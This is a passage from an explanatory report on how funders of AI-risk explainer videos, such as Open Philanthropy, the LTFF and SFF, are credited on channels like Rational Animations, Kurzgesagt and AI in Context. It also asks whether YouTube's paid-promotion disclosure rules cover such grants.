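A funding credit would matter most on the video that adapts Holden Karnofsky's essays, because he was co-chief executive of the studio's largest funder. Viewers can't judge whether the studio chose the essays purely on their merits unless they know about this connection. The end credits would be the natural place to mention it.

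### AI in Context

80,000 Hours put its name in the title of the post that launched AI in Context, and Chana and Floyd introduced themselves as part of the charity's new video programme. The charity both produces the channel and is its immediate source of money. *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two videos* lists costs, which are more useful to a donor than the size of a grant.

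It is harder to find out who gave 80,000 Hours the money. SFF's grants to the charity, for example, were for general support and came before the channel existed. A viewer would have to look up the charity's donors separately, and still couldn't match a donor to a video.

Both posts were on forums for people already interested in effective altruism. They don't show what the first video's millions of viewers could read beneath it, or whether the credits named 80,000 Hours.

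### What the funders published and what they asked for

The funders' records have the information that the acknowledgements lack. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)*, for example, gives the date, amount, length and purpose of the studio's largest grant. But a viewer needs the funder's name to find such a page, and the amount listed may have changed since it was first published. Someone who sees "Open Philanthropy Project" under an old video also has to work out that the organisation is now called Coefficient Giving.

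These pages aren't fully independent accounts either. Open Philanthropy noted on the page for Kurzgesagt's first contract that Kurzgesagt's staff had reviewed the text before publication. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it also lets a grantee object to embarrassing details.

None of the three main funders is known to require video makers to credit it. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its grants to Rational Animations and its contracts with Kurzgesagt give the purpose of the money but don't mention credit, though the agreements themselves may include terms on it. The LTFF's database and SFF's list wouldn't include such terms even if they existed. The LTFF also let grantees ask to stay out of its public reports, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule that every grantee must name the fund.

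On its page for potential partners, *Let's create together!*, Kurzgesagt offers to make an organisation "a credited sponsor" if it covers the production costs of a video. The page lists Open Philanthropy among past partners, along with the European Union, the Red Cross and several others. Open Philanthropy's credit on *The Last Human* may therefore have been standard treatment for anyone who paid for a whole video. Under this policy, a funder that paid for translations or part of a studio's wages wouldn't necessarily get a credit.

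A funder could easily close most of this gap by asking channels to add one line to each video description, naming the funder and linking to its grant page, which would list the amount. The line might put some people off, and it might give others the false impression that the funder had approved the script. Kurzgesagt's experience suggests that listing the amounts only on the funder's website doesn't prevent arguments about the funding, because critics read those pages even if most viewers don't.

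### Does a grant count as paid promotion?

YouTube's rules on disclosing payments are mainly about advertising. According to YouTube's *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels*, creators must tick a box if a video includes branded content, sponsorships, endorsements or other commercial relationships. YouTube then shows a label at the start of the video.

A general grant probably doesn't trigger the label, although YouTube's definitions don't mention grants. *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* defines a sponsored video as one "financed in whole or in part by a company", and adds that sponsorships generally promote the other party's brand, message or product. Miles's stipend paid for his time, and the LTFF had nothing to sell. Open Philanthropy's grants to Rational Animations paid for animation on a range of subjects, not for videos promoting Open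 Philanthropy.

YouTube's rule comes closer to covering Kurzgesagt's contracts. Open Philanthropy commissioned videos on subjects it cared about, and a strict reader could call longtermism its "message". Rational Animations' video with ControlAI is a stronger case if ControlAI paid for it, because the studio directly asked viewers to join the group. Whether the rule applies would then depend on whether YouTube counts a campaign group as a company. Of these cases, the rule clearly covers only Brilliant's sponsorship of Kurzgesagt's AI video.

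YouTube's paid promotion label wouldn't tell viewers much about a funder anyway. In an earlier version of its guidance, *Add paid product placements, sponsorships & endorsements*, YouTube described a ten-second message that said the video contained paid promotion and linked to a general explanation, but didn't name the company or give the amount. YouTube also warned creators that local laws might require them to do more.

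YouTube has since become stricter about undeclared deals. PPC Land's *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose* reports that YouTube will use its own detection systems to label commercial relationships that creators haven't declared. Relevant Audience, a marketing firm, dates the announcement to 3 September 2026. If those systems look for phrases such as "sponsored by", they could flag a channel that openly thanks a foundation and miss one that never mentions its grant.
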